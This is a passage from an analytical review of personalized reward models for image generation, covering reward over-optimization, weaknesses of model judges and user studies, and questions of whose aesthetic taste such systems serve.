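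To judge the new images, the team trained a second model on the same ratings to predict whether each user would like a picture. None of the people who rated the photographs judged the new images themselves. *Diffusion Priors for Lightweight Personalized Image Generation*, a later abstract on the ICLR 2026 website, reports that REBECA outperforms its baselines but gives no figures. It also presents the method as a way to learn from clicks, which are easier to collect than ratings. Because REBECA identifies people by a user number, it would need some ratings from a new user and further training before it could make pictures for them.

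PASTA, which Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, collects feedback over several turns. The user reacts to a set of images, and the system uses the reaction to propose the next set. The advantage over a fixed history is that the feedback concerns the picture the user wants now. If the user rejects the city street in the first round, the system can return to the concrete wall. However, each picture takes more of the user's time, while a saved user vector requires none.

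### When the score rises and the picture gets worse

Any of these methods can push a reward too far. Suppose Maria likes more saturation up to a level of 3 and then likes it less, so that a level of 6 appeals to her no more than a level of 0. If all the training images lie between 0 and 3, she always picks the more saturated one, and a weighted-sum reward learns a positive weight on saturation. This reward predicts her choices perfectly within that range, but a search that maximizes it will go past 3. At 6, the score is twice what it was at 3, but she likes the image no more than one at 0. Researchers call this over-optimization.

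Maerten and colleagues ran their prompt search with their own predictor and with two pooled rewards, HPSv3 and Q-Align. Searching with either pooled reward produced oversaturated pictures. The pictures also lost realism with Q-Align, and varied erratically from one round to the next with HPSv3.

A user study supports this impression. Six people made 7,650 comparisons between images for 18 prompts. The team fitted a Bradley-Terry model to their choices and reported the results as Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. The last column below converts these ratings to expected win rates against the original image.

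| Reward used in the search | Elo score | Expected wins against the original |
|---|---|---|
| PAMELA, set to the viewer | 1065 | 57% |
| None (original image) | 1016 | – |
| HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Q-Align | 922 | 37% |

Searching with either pooled reward left people worse off than not searching. This is striking for HPSv3, which was only two points less accurate than PAMELA on ordinary pairs from unseen users. Accuracy on existing images is evidently a poor predictor of what happens when a search looks for high scores. Stopping once the score no longer improves doesn't help, since the score can keep rising while the picture gets worse.

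This test does not establish that personal rewards resist over-optimization better than pooled ones. PAMELA's training images came partly from FLUX.2, the generator used here, so the search probably produced the kind of images PAMELA had been trained to rate. HPSv3 was trained mostly on images from older generators. The six viewers had also supplied ratings for PAMELA's training. A fair test would need to compare PAMELA with a pooled reward trained on the same ratings.

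PAMELA also has a bias that a search can exploit. For a prompt about floating mossy rocks "inspired by surrealist art", it steered the pictures towards photographic realism. Maerten and colleagues count this as a strength because they believe people prefer realistic pictures to the usual AI style, but someone who asked for surrealism might not want realism.

### Are rewards fitted on few choices easier to exploit?

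There is a good theoretical reason to expect so. Suppose a user's 50 true weights form a vector w of length 1, and fitting adds an independent error with standard deviation s to each weight. If a search moves an image's scores in the direction of the fitted weights ŵ, the reward overstates the user's gain by a factor of about

$$\frac{\hat{w}\cdot\hat{w}}{w\cdot\hat{w}} \approx 1 + 50\,s^2$$

The predicted gain is 1.5 times the real one when s = 0.1 and 5.5 times when s = 0.3. At 0.3, most of the change in the image is to things the user doesn't care about. Fitting errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of choices, so reducing s from 0.3 to 0.1 takes about nine times as many choices. The user still gains something in this example because the scores are accurate. In practice, the needless changes can also push the image into a range that the scores don't measure well, as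 happened with Maria's saturation.

PAT's penalty on personal deviations reduces this danger, but it also makes the images less personal. Having only 50 weights helps too, because a user's reward can't depend on features that the shared scores miss. The reward can still put a large weight on one flawed score, whose errors would matter less in an average. Wrong weights on overlapping scores did little harm when PAT predicted artificial users' choices, but they would matter if a search found unusual images on which those scores no longer agree.

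In PAMELA's tests, cutting a new user's ratings from 15 to five or ten lowered the predictor's accuracy from 66.3% to about 63.7%, slightly below HPSv3's. Using 20 or 25 ratings gave about 65%. The team identified 15 as the best number from results on the test set, so 66.3% is probably slightly optimistic. These figures measure accuracy on existing images, and HPSv3's results show that such accuracy is a poor guide to behaviour under search.

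The steering tests of PAMELA and PAT don't answer the question. PAMELA's six viewers were users seen in training, with long records. PAT's 631 users had histories of different lengths, but *Personalize at Test Time* gives only one win rate for all of them. PAT's results do provide some evidence against severe over-optimization. On four general measures of quality and match with the prompt, its pictures beat the originals between 45% and 52% of the time, so the search did little damage that those measures could detect, perhaps because it moved the noise so little.

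Researchers could measure the effect of history length by fitting three rewards to the same person, using 5, 15 and 50 of their choices, and running the same search with each. The person would then rate the picture from every round without knowing which reward produced it. If rewards fitted to short histories are easier to exploit, the person's ratings should peak earlier for the five-choice reward and then fall while the score it assigns keeps rising.

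## Do the gains come from personal taste?

PPD wins about 80% of comparisons against an ordinary generator, and PAT wins 63%. A personalized model can win such comparisons without learning any individual's taste, so these win rates don't prove that the gains come from personal taste.

PPD may simply make better images for everybody. A user might prefer PPD's image to one from Stable Cascade, which had no preference training, even if PPD had based its image on someone else's history.

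PPD may also win because the judge shares its errors. In Dang and colleagues' test, the generator and the GPT-4o judge each get four of the user's past choices, apparently the same four. If a user usually likes muted pictures but happened to pick saturated ones in those four cases, both models will infer a taste for saturation. GPT-4o will count a saturated picture as a win, though the user would have rejected it.

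Comparing images made for the viewer with images made for someone else removes the effect of general improvement, since the same system makes both. If a model judges the images, errors it shares with the system can still affect the result, so the users themselves have to choose to rule those errors out.

### Pairs that divide two users

A diverging pair is two images that two users rank in opposite orders. A pooled reward ranks them the same way for both users, so it is right for one and wrong for the other. Its accuracy on such pairs is always 50%, and any improvement has to come from information about the user.

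On such pairs, Maerten and colleagues' PAMELA predictor gets 61.4% right for seen users and 55.2% for unseen ones. To judge whether that is a lot, one needs to know how well a perfect predictor would do, given that users' ratings are noisy. If ratings follow bell curves, a predictor whose scores correlate at ρ with a user's ratings ranks this share of all pairs correctly:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

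The formula works quite well for PAMELA. Its scores correlate at 0.47 with unseen users' ratings, so the formula predicts an accuracy of 66%, and the measured accuracy is 66.3%.

In an earlier example, shared taste accounted for 30% of the variance in ratings, private taste for 40% and noise for 30%. A perfect pooled reward would then have a ρ of √0.30, and a perfect personal reward a ρ of √0.70. The same assumptions determine the accuracy on diverging pairs.

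| Predictor | All pairs | Diverging pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect pooled reward | 68% | 50% |
| Perfect personal reward | 82% | 75% |

With these numbers, PAMELA would be nearly halfway from 50% to the ceiling for seen users and about a fifth of the way for unseen users. The real ceiling for PAMELA's images is unknown because the dataset has no repeated ratings.

The 50% baseline holds only if equal numbers of users prefer each image in a pair. If two users prefer image A and one prefers image B, a pooled reward that follows the majority is right 67% of the time. Maerten and colleagues don't say that they balanced the pairs this way, and they don't report HPSv3's accuracy on the same pairs, which would show whether the baseline is 50%. The 13,000 judgements for unseen users come from only 27 people.

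### A two-point lead on ordinary pairs

The next table covers all pairs from PAMELA's test with unseen users. The middle column shows how often each model matches an individual user's ranking, and the last column shows how often it matches the ranking by average rating. LAION Aesthetics, DeQA and Q-Align score an image without using the prompt.

| Model | Individual users | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
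| LAION Aesthetics | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| DeQA | 58.2% | 59.5% |
| Q-Align (aesthetics) | 59.3% | 61.1% |
| ImageReward | 59.8% | 57.6% |
| HPSv3 | 64.3% | 67.7% |
| PAMELA | 66.3% | 68.0% |

Maerten and colleagues claim in their abstract that PAMELA predicts individual liking more accurately than most existing models predict average liking. This is true, but mainly because the older models predict both individual and average liking poorly.

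PAMELA's lead over HPSv3 is more informative. PAMELA led by only 0.3 points when it predicted average ratings without information about the user, but by 2.0 points when it predicted individual users' ratings with that information. A model that was merely a better general judge of images should have had a similar lead on both tasks, so this is some evidence that PAMELA learned individual users' tastes.

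Results from PAMELA's own variants suggest that the gains don't come from personal taste. Average accuracy for unseen users across three datasets rose when the team removed the user vectors. The obvious check is to score individual users' pairs with the user information switched off. The team already had that version of the model, which it used to produce the average ratings, but the paper doesn't give its accuracy on individuals.

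Learning a user's personal taste may raise a model's overall accuracy only slightly. In the example with 30% shared taste, two users disagree on about 40% of pairs. A gain of 5.2 points on those pairs raises overall accuracy by about 2.1 points, which is close to PAMELA's lead over HPSv3. A developer looking only at overall accuracy could easily dismiss a gain of this size or credit it to better training data.

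Some measures have the opposite fault and make a model look personal when it isn't. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) warns that differences in how people use the rating scale can inflate correlations calculated over all users' ratings at once. In Leder's data on abstract paintings, judges' average ratings accounted for 13% of the variance. A model that predicted each judge's average for every painting would therefore correlate at √0.13, or 0.36, with the ratings, even though it couldn't predict which painting anyone preferred. Maerten and colleagues calculate the correlation separately for each user, which removes this advantage.

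### What happens without the near-ties

PAMELA records a preference even when a user's slider ratings of two images differ by a tiny amount, which may be noise. If a user's ratings of the same image vary from one occasion to the next with a standard deviation of 8 points out of 100, she will rate two images in the wrong order 43% of the time when she likes one 2 points more than the other. When she likes it 25 points more, the error rate falls to about 1%.

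Maerten and colleagues removed pairs whose ratings differed by less than a threshold. As they raised the threshold to the distance between neighbouring labels on the slider, such as "fair" and "good", PAMELA's accuracy rose to nearly 80%. They conclude that its low accuracy on the full set comes largely from the continuous rating scale, not from a real failure of the model.

But accuracy would rise like this even if the ratings contained no noise, because any partly accurate predictor is more likely to order a pair correctly when its ratings are far apart. At a correlation of 0.47, removing every pair whose ratings differ by less than one standard deviation of the rating differences raises accuracy from 66% to 78%. The calculation is the same whether the predictor's mistakes come from noise or from tastes it has failed to learn.

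Pooled rewards also become more accurate on the remaining pairs, so an accuracy of 80% is weak evidence of personalization. The lead over HPSv3 is more relevant, and it widened only slightly.

### Images made for someone else

The best evidence that a personal reward can steer images towards an individual comes from PAMELA's user study. Six viewers compared original images, versions steered by HPSv3 and Q-Align, and versions that PAMELA had optimized for each of the six, without knowing how any image was made. The 7,650 comparisons therefore include many between an image optimized for the viewer and one optimized for somebody else.

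Images made for another viewer had an Elo score of 1038, compared with 1065 for the viewer's own images and 1016 for the originals. The 27-point gap between own and other corresponds to an expected win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-27/400}} \approx 0.54$$

The viewer would pick the image personalized for them about 54 times in 100. The same rate would result if that image were clearly better in eight of the 100 comparisons and the viewer chose at random in the other 92.

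A viewer's own images beat the originals by 49 points, and images made for other people beat them by 22. Nearly half of the improvement is therefore general, or at least reflects taste that these six viewers share. If the personalized images were compared only with the originals, all of the improvement would seem to come from personalization.

The personal part of the gain is also uncertain. Nine images per prompt make 36 pairs, and only five of them compare a viewer's own image with another viewer's. If the team showed all pairs equally often, there were about 1,060 such comparisons, which gives a margin of error of three percentage points. The margin is wider for people in general, because there were only six viewers. All six had also supplied training data, so the effect would probably be smaller for new users, whose preferences PAMELA predicts less well.

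ViPer's user study found a far larger personal effect. People ranked their own image first out of eight 65.4% of the time, which under a Bradley-Terry-style model corresponds to preferring it to another user's image in 93% of direct comparisons. Some users may have recognized their own comments, which could have inflated the result. But ViPer can also change an image's whole style, whereas PAMELA mostly altered lighting, camera angle and viewpoint. The size of the personal effect evidently depends a lot on how strongly a method changes the image, so 54% shouldn't be taken as a limit.

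Experiments with chatbots show a similar split between general and personal gains. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people preferred models tuned on human feedback to an untuned one. Tailoring the tuning to the individual added only 0.113 to the log-odds of being chosen, equivalent to a head-to-head win rate of about 53%. This difference was of borderline statistical significance. When the prompt included information about the user, people chose the model less often than the generic one. *PRISM-X* concludes that most of the advantage came from tuning on diverse feedback.

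### Two verdicts on the same judge

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers often ask a vision-language model to choose on the user's behalf. Two papers measured how well GPT-4o does this for Pick-a-Pic users and got very different results. Lee and colleagues measured this while testing PIGReward.

| | PPD paper | PIGReward paper |
|---|---|---|
| Past choices shown to GPT-4o | 4 | 8 |
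| Each pair judged in both orders | Yes | Not reported |
| Inconsistent answers | Dropped | No filter reported |
| Agreement with the user's choice | 83% | 46.9% |

The filter in the PPD test removes every pair for which GPT-4o changes its answer when the images swap places. On such a pair, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, which makes 50% on average. If a share k of the pairs survives the filter, the accuracy on all pairs is

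$$0.83\,k + 0.50\,(1 - k)$$

GPT-4o's accuracy on all of the pairs would be 66.5% if half of them were kept and 76.4% if 80% were kept. Dang and colleagues don't say how many were kept.

The filter can't fully explain GPT-4o's 46.9% accuracy, because this formula never gives a value below 50%. If the PIGReward test had close to one comparison for each of its 10,000 listed users, 46.9% is also too far below 50% to be chance. The set-up probably either pushed GPT-4o towards the rejected image or counted unusable answers as mistakes. For example, a preference for the second image would lower GPT-4o's accuracy if the chosen image more often came first.

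Ties don't explain GPT-4o's result, since it scores 46.7% under the paper's other way of treating them. But HPSv2 drops from 50.1% to 6.7%, so scores on this test can depend heavily on how the test handles ties. GPT-4o scored 76% on PIP, another of the paper's datasets, so it can use a history in at least some cases.

The 83% may also be too high because Pick-a-Pic's images repeat. If a winning image from the examples reappears in the test pair, GPT-4o can pick it again without learning anything about the user's taste. Dang and colleagues kept the prompts in their test sets out of the generator's training data, but they don't describe a similar separation between the judge's examples and its test pair.

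Other results suggest that 83% is high for an ordinary pair. In a test described earlier, ten human experts saw eight choices per user and correctly predicted 57.6% of further choices. *PrefGen* (2025) reports that its predictor matched ten human experts on Pick-a-Pic pairs, and calls it a "robust proxy" for users' preferences. If experts are this bad at guessing a stranger's taste, matching them is weak evidence that the predictor is a good proxy.

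*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) found the same pattern with text. Language models that judged on behalf of a described person had low and inconsistent agreement with that person's real choices. When the models also stated their certainty, agreement rose above 80% on the cases where they were confident. Such a judge is useful for easy cases, but a win rate measured on those cases may not hold for the rest.

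Dropping ties has a similar effect. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support by chatbots, two model judges agreed on 66% to 76% of comparisons when ties counted as answers. On comparisons that neither judge called a tie, they agreed 82% to 91% of the time.

### Why a judge's errors matter

Random errors by a judge make a good method look worse than it is. If the judge matches users with probability a, and its mistakes have nothing to do with which system made the image, a true win rate of w appears as

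$$w_{\text{observed}} = a\,w + (1-a)(1-w)$$

With GPT-4o's accuracy at 83%, the observed win rate can't exceed 83%, even if every user prefers the new method. PPD's reported win rate for seen users is exactly 83%, which, taken literally, would mean that all of them preferred PPD's image to Stable Cascade's. More likely, GPT-4o's mistakes favour PPD, or these pairs were easier than the ones used to measure GPT-4o's accuracy.

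PAT's 63% win rate relies on GPT-5.5 as the judge, and *Personalize at Test Time* reports no check of its judgments against real users' choices. If GPT-5.5 agreed with users 80% of the time and its mistakes were random, the true win rate would be 72%. If it agreed with them only 65% of the time, the true rate would be 93%. If its mistakes favoured PAT, the true rate could be below 63%. Testing whether GPT-5.5 can predict choices that Pick-a-Pic's users have already made could narrow this range with little effort.

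The PAT test is better protected against shared errors than PPD's. PAT fits its weights to recorded choices and does not use the profile that GPT-5.5 writes. PAT also beat the method that adds a written profile to the prompt, even though one would expect a judge working from a written profile to favour that method. PAT's pictures showed no overall improvement on the four general quality scores, so the gains are also unlikely to come from images that are better for everybody. But nobody compared a picture made with a user's own weights to one made with another user's weights.

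Some judging methods measure how closely an image resembles a reference more than how much the user likes it. In *Instant Preference Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), GPT-4o receives one reference image, infers why a person might like it, and picks the new image that best fits this explanation. A method that copies the reference image's style will do well, even if the user liked the image for its subject.

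Checking that several model judges agree doesn't solve the problem. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three models and three people score legal reasoning. Agreement on comprehensiveness was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the people, where 0 is chance. Each model's scores had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the people's average. The people agreed so little that even an ideal judge's correlation with their average could probably not have been much above 0.5. Still, the models clearly agreed with each other for reasons that the people didn't share.

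### What a sound test needs

Real users should make the final choices, and they should all judge images for the same prompts, so that researchers can show each user the images made for another user. These prompts should not appear in the users' histories, so that a model can't succeed by memorizing specific images from them.

For each prompt, a user would see four images in random pairs: the original, one steered by a pooled reward, one steered by the user's own reward and one steered by another user's reward. The pooled reward should be trained on the same ratings as the personal one, and every search should use the same amount of computing. The gap between the original and the pooled image measures the general improvement, and the gap between the image steered by the user's own reward and the one steered by another user's measures the personal part. PPD could add the other-user control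 without new training by swapping in another user's four examples, and PAT could do so by swapping in another user's 50 weights.

Users should also judge some pairs twice, preferably at least a week apart so that they don't just remember their first answer. If a user repeats a choice with probability c, and slips equally often on every pair, the best accuracy any predictor could reach is

$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{2c - 1}}{2}$$

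The accuracy ceiling is 90% for users who repeat 82% of their choices and about 82% for those who repeat 70%. These ceilings would be somewhat lower if users slip more often on some pairs than others. An accuracy of 66% would be a poor result for the first group and a fairer one for the second.

Other people's guesses about a user's taste provide a lower reference point. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026), ten predictors, five of them people, predicted how each of 30 participants would rank sets of nine images. The participants then picked the orderings closest to their own taste, and every AI predictor scored better than the human ones. A personalized reward should at least beat a person who has seen the same examples, but one that does could still fall far below the user's own consistency.

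To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 54%, a study needs about 1,200 comparisons between images personalized for the viewer and images personalized for someone else, even if all are independent. Repeated choices by the same person aren't independent, so a hundred viewers making a dozen comparisons each would be much more informative than PAMELA's six viewers making well over a hundred each.

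Researchers should also report results by group, because an average can hide losses. If 90% of viewers gain five points of accuracy and the other 10% lose ten, the average still rises by 3.5 points. *Correct for Whom?* (Goree, Khoo and Crandall, 2023) connects the evaluation of personalized models to an argument from feminist aesthetics that supposedly objective standards tend to be biased. A breakdown by age and gender alone could miss the people a model serves worst, given what Chen and colleagues found about education and experience with art. Detecting an effect as small as PAMELA's takes about 1,200 comparisons per group, which is probably why no study has reported results this way yet.

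## Whose taste still counts after personalization

In the earlier example, sixty people prefer a saturated picture and forty prefer a muted one, and a model trained on a pooled reward gives all of them the saturated picture. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says such training can behave like a hidden social welfare function, a rule for combining many people's interests.

People usually need a rule for settling disagreements when they have to share something, such as a road or a law. Two people who type the same prompt on their own screens can each get the picture they like without either losing anything, so they have nothing to vote on. For pictures with one viewer, this is a good argument that personalization resolves disagreement about taste.

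In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways an AI system can be pluralistic. An Overton pluralistic system presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A distributionally pluralistic system gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. A steerably pluralistic system adapts its answer faithfully to a given perspective or group. Their examples are chatbots, but they expect the definitions to carry over to images. The table applies these definitions to the hundred viewers.

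| System | What viewers see | Viewers who get a picture they like |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | The saturated picture | 60 |
| Distributional | The saturated picture 60% of the time, at random | 52 on average |
| Overton | Both pictures side by side | 100 |
| Steerable | The version for their own taste | 100, if the system knows it |

Personalized rewards aim for the last row. This is difficult because the system has to know each viewer's taste and be able to produce the matching picture. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a system can respond to information about a user without representing that user faithfully. Whether the representation is faithful depends on earlier decisions by people other than the viewer, and critics argue that personalization only moves the question of whose taste counts into those decisions.

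### Scores that somebody had to label

A user's weights apply to shared scores, and other people's judgements shaped those scores. In its test with artificial users, *Personalize at Test Time* builds each user's taste from five existing scores. One is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which developers also used to select training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion.

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced whose taste this predictor reflects. About 60% of its training images came from an English-language photography contest website. Another 34% were generated images rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, of whom the 50 most active supplied 87.4% of the ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the rest. Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of the non-profit LAION, built the predictor alone. He chose its design by looking at the results and attributed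 the balance between the datasets to his "subjective taste".

The researchers then scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. None of these were African, Oceanian, Native American, Egyptian or Islamic works, which Taylor and colleagues interpret as a western bias. But none of the 30,011 Greek and Roman works reached 6.5 either, and their median score was the lowest of any department, while 60 Japanese woodblock prints did reach it. The predictor gives higher scores to flat, realistic pictures than to photographs of objects, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the gap is cultural.

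The preference for realism is clearer in a second collection, WikiArt, which is mostly modern Western art. There, 634 of 10,733 realist works scored at least 6.5, compared with none of 4,968 abstract paintings.

A personal weight can only partly correct this. Someone who loves abstract painting could get a negative weight on the predictor's score. But abstract paintings and the museum's costume collection had the same median score, 4.94, so the negative weight would favour a photograph of a dress as much as an abstract painting unless another dimension separates them. Newer scores have their own biases. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) warns that generators which default to attractive faces could reinforce narrow beauty ideals.

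Recruiting a broader set of raters would help only if training preserves their disagreements. The contest photographs had about 210 ratings each, and the researchers who first compiled them found that the photographs with the most disagreement tended to be unconventional. Schuhmann trained on the average ratings, which lost this information, and averaging the ratings of a more varied panel would lose it too. A better remedy is to learn the dimensions from the disagreements, as PAL does with its prototypes.

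Lee and colleagues' PIGReward infers new dimensions for each user instead of using a fixed list. This avoids a single panel's categories, but what the model detects still depends on its training, including the judgements that GPT-4o wrote for it.

### What a newcomer gets

A user with no history gets a default, which in PAT is the population weights. In the Pick-a-Pic test, those weights came from the 631 people with the most recorded choices. Maerten and colleagues get a general prediction from PAMELA by leaving out the user's identity and setting the demographic profile to zeros. This prediction matches average ratings about as well as HPSv3 does, so in practice it is another pooled reward.

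The default soon matters less for someone who makes a few choices. It matters a lot for people who never create an account or who clear their history, because they get pictures chosen for the average taste of other users every time. A developer can reduce this effect by showing newcomers varied pictures, as in the Overton row of the table. If the first two pictures are a saturated version and a muted one, most people will see something they like, and the developer will learn more from their choice than from a choice between two similar pictures.

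Another option is to borrow from similar users. *PALATE* (2026), a paper on portrait retouching, says most personalized methods don't explicitly capture the patterns that recur among people with similar taste. PAMELA's predictor comes close when it blends the vectors of the five training users nearest to a newcomer, but this can fail people with rare tastes. If 2% of people share a certain taste, there is an 80% chance that fewer than five of the 156 training users share it, in which case the blend has to include someone with a different taste.

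More data would largely solve this. With 1,560 people, an average of about 31 would share the taste. But the extra people have to come from a population in which that taste exists, and developers can't recruit by taste before they have measured it. They can recruit by age or country, so they need to know whether demographic labels reliably predict who departs from the average.

### Kant and the average viewer

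*Correct for Whom?*, a 2023 study by Goree, Khoo and Crandall, starts its discussion of whose taste counts with Immanuel Kant. Kant held that when people call something beautiful, they mean that every rational person should agree. He thought that people disagree because "interest", such as desire or the hope of future pleasure, influences their judgements, and that if they set it aside, they reach a disinterested judgement that is the same for everyone.

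Goree and colleagues see the same structure in research on image aesthetics. Researchers treat the average rating as the disinterested judgement, then explain each person's deviation from it by factors such as demographics, personality or a preference for certain subjects. A personalized model adds the deviation back to the average.

Feminist philosophers object that the supposedly neutral judge had a particular social position. Kant thought women were naturally drawn to the decorative and men to the sublime, and his contemporary Edmund Burke associated light skin with beauty. Philosophers of the period tended to dismiss people who disagreed, especially women and non-Europeans, as irrational. On this view, an average taste also reflects a particular perspective, and calling it objective makes other tastes look like errors.

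The researchers derived predictions from the two positions. If the Kantian view is right, average scores should fit everyone about equally well, and features of the viewer or the image should explain the disagreements. The feminist critique predicts that average scores will fit some people better than others and that these features won't explain why.

To test this, they collected new judgements for AADB, a set of photographs with published average ratings. Their dataset, PR-AADB, contains 16,548 labelled pairs from 165 adults in the United States, mostly recruited through a university mailing list. Each person was due to judge 20 pairs shared by all participants and 80 unique to that person. Participants chose the photograph they enjoyed more, or said they enjoyed both, enjoyed neither, or found the two too different to compare. In the analysis, those last three answers counted as "no preference".

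The published scores predicted 42.7% of the answers on average, but accuracy for individual participants ranged from 28.75% to 57.5%. Goree and colleagues conclude that the scores represent some people's taste significantly better than others'.

The range is weaker evidence than it looks, because each person's accuracy comes from only 80 pairs. Even if the scores fitted everyone equally well, chance would spread the results with a standard deviation of

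$$\sqrt{\frac{0.427 \times 0.573}{80}} \approx 0.055$$

Among 165 people, that would typically produce a range from about 28% to 57%, almost exactly what the study found. Some differences are probably real, since 12 people scored below the one in three expected from guessing, and chance would put only about seven there. But the main finding is that the published scores fitted nearly everyone badly, perhaps partly because the original raters judged "aesthetic" quality, while the new ones judged enjoyment.

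Age, gender, race, education and first language did not significantly predict who agreed with the published scores. Together with the photographs' attributes and content, they explained only 2.3% of the disagreement. People's answers matched the published scores more often for some nature subjects, and less often for photographs with rifles or military uniforms. However, if participants differed little in how often they agreed with the scores, there was little for demographics to explain. Chen and colleagues found that education and experience with art mattered, so this study, whose participants were mostly university contacts, doesn't show that such traits are useless. Still, it gives developers reason to doubt that recruiting by age and gender will produce a panel with varied tastes.

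The result for personalization is much stronger. Goree and colleagues took a personalized model from 2017 and fitted it to each person's answers on the 20 shared pairs. Average accuracy on the other 80 pairs did not change significantly, but its standard deviation across people rose from 6.5 points to 12.9. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 5.5 points, so this time most of the spread reflects real differences between people. A person's accuracy before personalization didn't predict their accuracy afterwards. Personalization evidently helped some people and hurt others, and the researchers couldn't tell in advance who would gain.

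This supports the view that personalization changes whose taste counts. The pooled scores served everybody poorly, while the personalized ones favoured people whose taste the model could learn from 20 answers. Newer models may do better, and some of the difference between people may come from how they answered. With so few examples, a model might predict "no preference" for nearly every pair, which would be right more often for people who often gave that answer. An average such as PAMELA's 66.3% can't show whether newer models also serve some people better than others.

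### The generator's range and the provider's rules

Even with a perfect personal reward model, a user can't get a picture that the generator can't make. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested this with 300 prompts for pictures that depart from conventional beauty, for example through poor lighting, clashing colours or a bleak mood. They generated one picture from each prompt and another from a plain prompt for the same scene. A vision-language model then judged which picture better matched the unconventional prompt, and its judgements agreed well with human ones.

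The worst result came from DanceFlux, a version of the generator FLUX tuned on the pooled reward HPSv2.1 and a prompt-matching score. Its attempt at the unconventional picture was the better match only about 36% of the time. A separate test automatically scored, from 0 to 1, how well each generator's faces showed a requested emotion. DanceFlux scored lower than standard FLUX on angry faces (0.27 against 0.51) but higher on happy ones (0.61 against 0.50).

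HPSv3 has the same tendency. For unconventional prompts, it scored the picture that matched the prompt higher in only 38% of cases. When the prompt asked for an angry face, it scored the angry version above a happy one 19% of the time. Guo and colleagues connect such results to the raters, 89% of whom were between 18 and 40, and to the filter that removed pairs on which raters disagreed.

Someone who likes bleak pictures gets little from a personal reward that can only choose among DanceFlux's cheerful ones. PAT's search wouldn't help much, since it stays close to the starting noise. But Google's Nano Banana scored 0.84 for angry faces, and Guo and colleagues say it is good at both conventional and unconventional pictures. In the FLUX family, the best model for unconventional prompts was Flux Krea, whose developers had tuned it to their own team's taste instead of a general average. Developers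 can therefore widen a model's range by tuning less heavily, or for a different goal.

The provider also decides which pictures to allow. Sorensen and colleagues point out that someone must decide which attributes users may steer a system towards, and hate speech is an obvious candidate for exclusion. Guo and colleagues worry that, for legal or marketing reasons, developers will also exclude pictures that are merely unpleasant. They report that much of the earlier safety research labelled images as violence or self-harm only because the images showed negative emotions.

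User controls are a good remedy for excessive caution about style. They can't settle every case, because some pictures, such as a sexual image of a real person, harm people other than the viewer. A broader panel wouldn't resolve the disagreement either, since Rastogi and colleagues found that groups differ over which images to flag. Guo and colleagues discuss a proposal to let administrators set safety levels for different age groups. This would move the decision from the generator's developer to whoever runs the service, but not to the viewer.

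### Three viewers and one picture

Even with personalized rewards, viewers' preferences still have to be combined when several people see the same picture. Alibaba's merchants, for instance, choose fashion images that many shoppers will see. If a personal reward model perfectly predicted how three viewers would rate three candidate pictures from 1 to 10, choosing one picture for all of them would still require a rule for combining their ratings.

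| Picture | Viewer 1 | Viewer 2 | Viewer 3 | Mean | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6.33 | 1 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 6 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.67 | 5 |

Two of the three viewers like X best, so X wins a majority vote. A rule that maximizes the happiness of the worst-off viewer selects Y, and Z has the highest mean. Perfect predictions don't determine which rule to use, and people using a pooled reward would adopt one without noticing. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) restates the result that Bradley-Terry training ranks options by Borda count, which is highest for X here.

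Sorensen and colleagues propose making the rule explicit. They treat the viewers as a jury and combine the ratings j of its n members with a formula that has one adjustable number, α:

$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{j_1^{1-\alpha} + j_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + j_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

At α = 0, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As α grows, low ratings count for more, until only the lowest one matters. At α = 1, the geometric mean replaces the formula. In this example, Z wins for α below 2 and Y for α above 2. X never wins, although most viewers like it best.

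The mean also assumes that a rating point represents the same amount of liking for every viewer. If viewer 3 expressed the same feelings with numbers half as large (0.5, 3 and 5), the means would be 6.17 for X and 5 for each of the others, so X would win. The rule that protects the worst-off viewer assumes even more, because it compares levels of liking as well as differences. Adding six points to all of viewer 3's ratings wouldn't change which image has the highest mean, but would make X the best choice under the worst-off rule.

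Rewards fitted to different people aren't on a common scale. In a Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores reflects how consistently a person chooses one picture over the other. Someone who picks their favourite 90% of the time has a gap of 2.2, and someone who picks it 73% of the time has a gap of 1, though both may care equally. Averaging their rewards would give the more consistent person over twice the influence. PAT adds another distortion by pulling each person's weights towards the population's, which makes people with few recorded choices look more average than they are.

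Standardizing each viewer's ratings before averaging them would make X win here. But it assumes that everyone has the same range of feeling, which is also a decision about how much each person counts. When a group can see more than one picture, it may be better to show several and let the group discuss the choice.

### A camera without a shutter button

User controls are the most common answer to concerns about built-in taste, so it matters whether people can use them. Goree explains in *When Algorithms Approach Subjective Problems, Who Are They Correct For?* that a recent phone often takes a short video when its owner takes a photo, then keeps the frame that scores best on a few simple measures. Few owners know that software made this choice.

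Goree, Domingo and Crandall (2025), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of Aesthetic Quality Assessment Models Using a Smartphone Camera Application*, tested a camera app that uses a model instead of a shutter button to choose which photos to keep. The app takes a photo every second and saves it only if the model scores it at least 10% above the average of the previous ten. Twelve students walked around with the app and tried four models, from a simple measure of sharp edges to deep neural networks.

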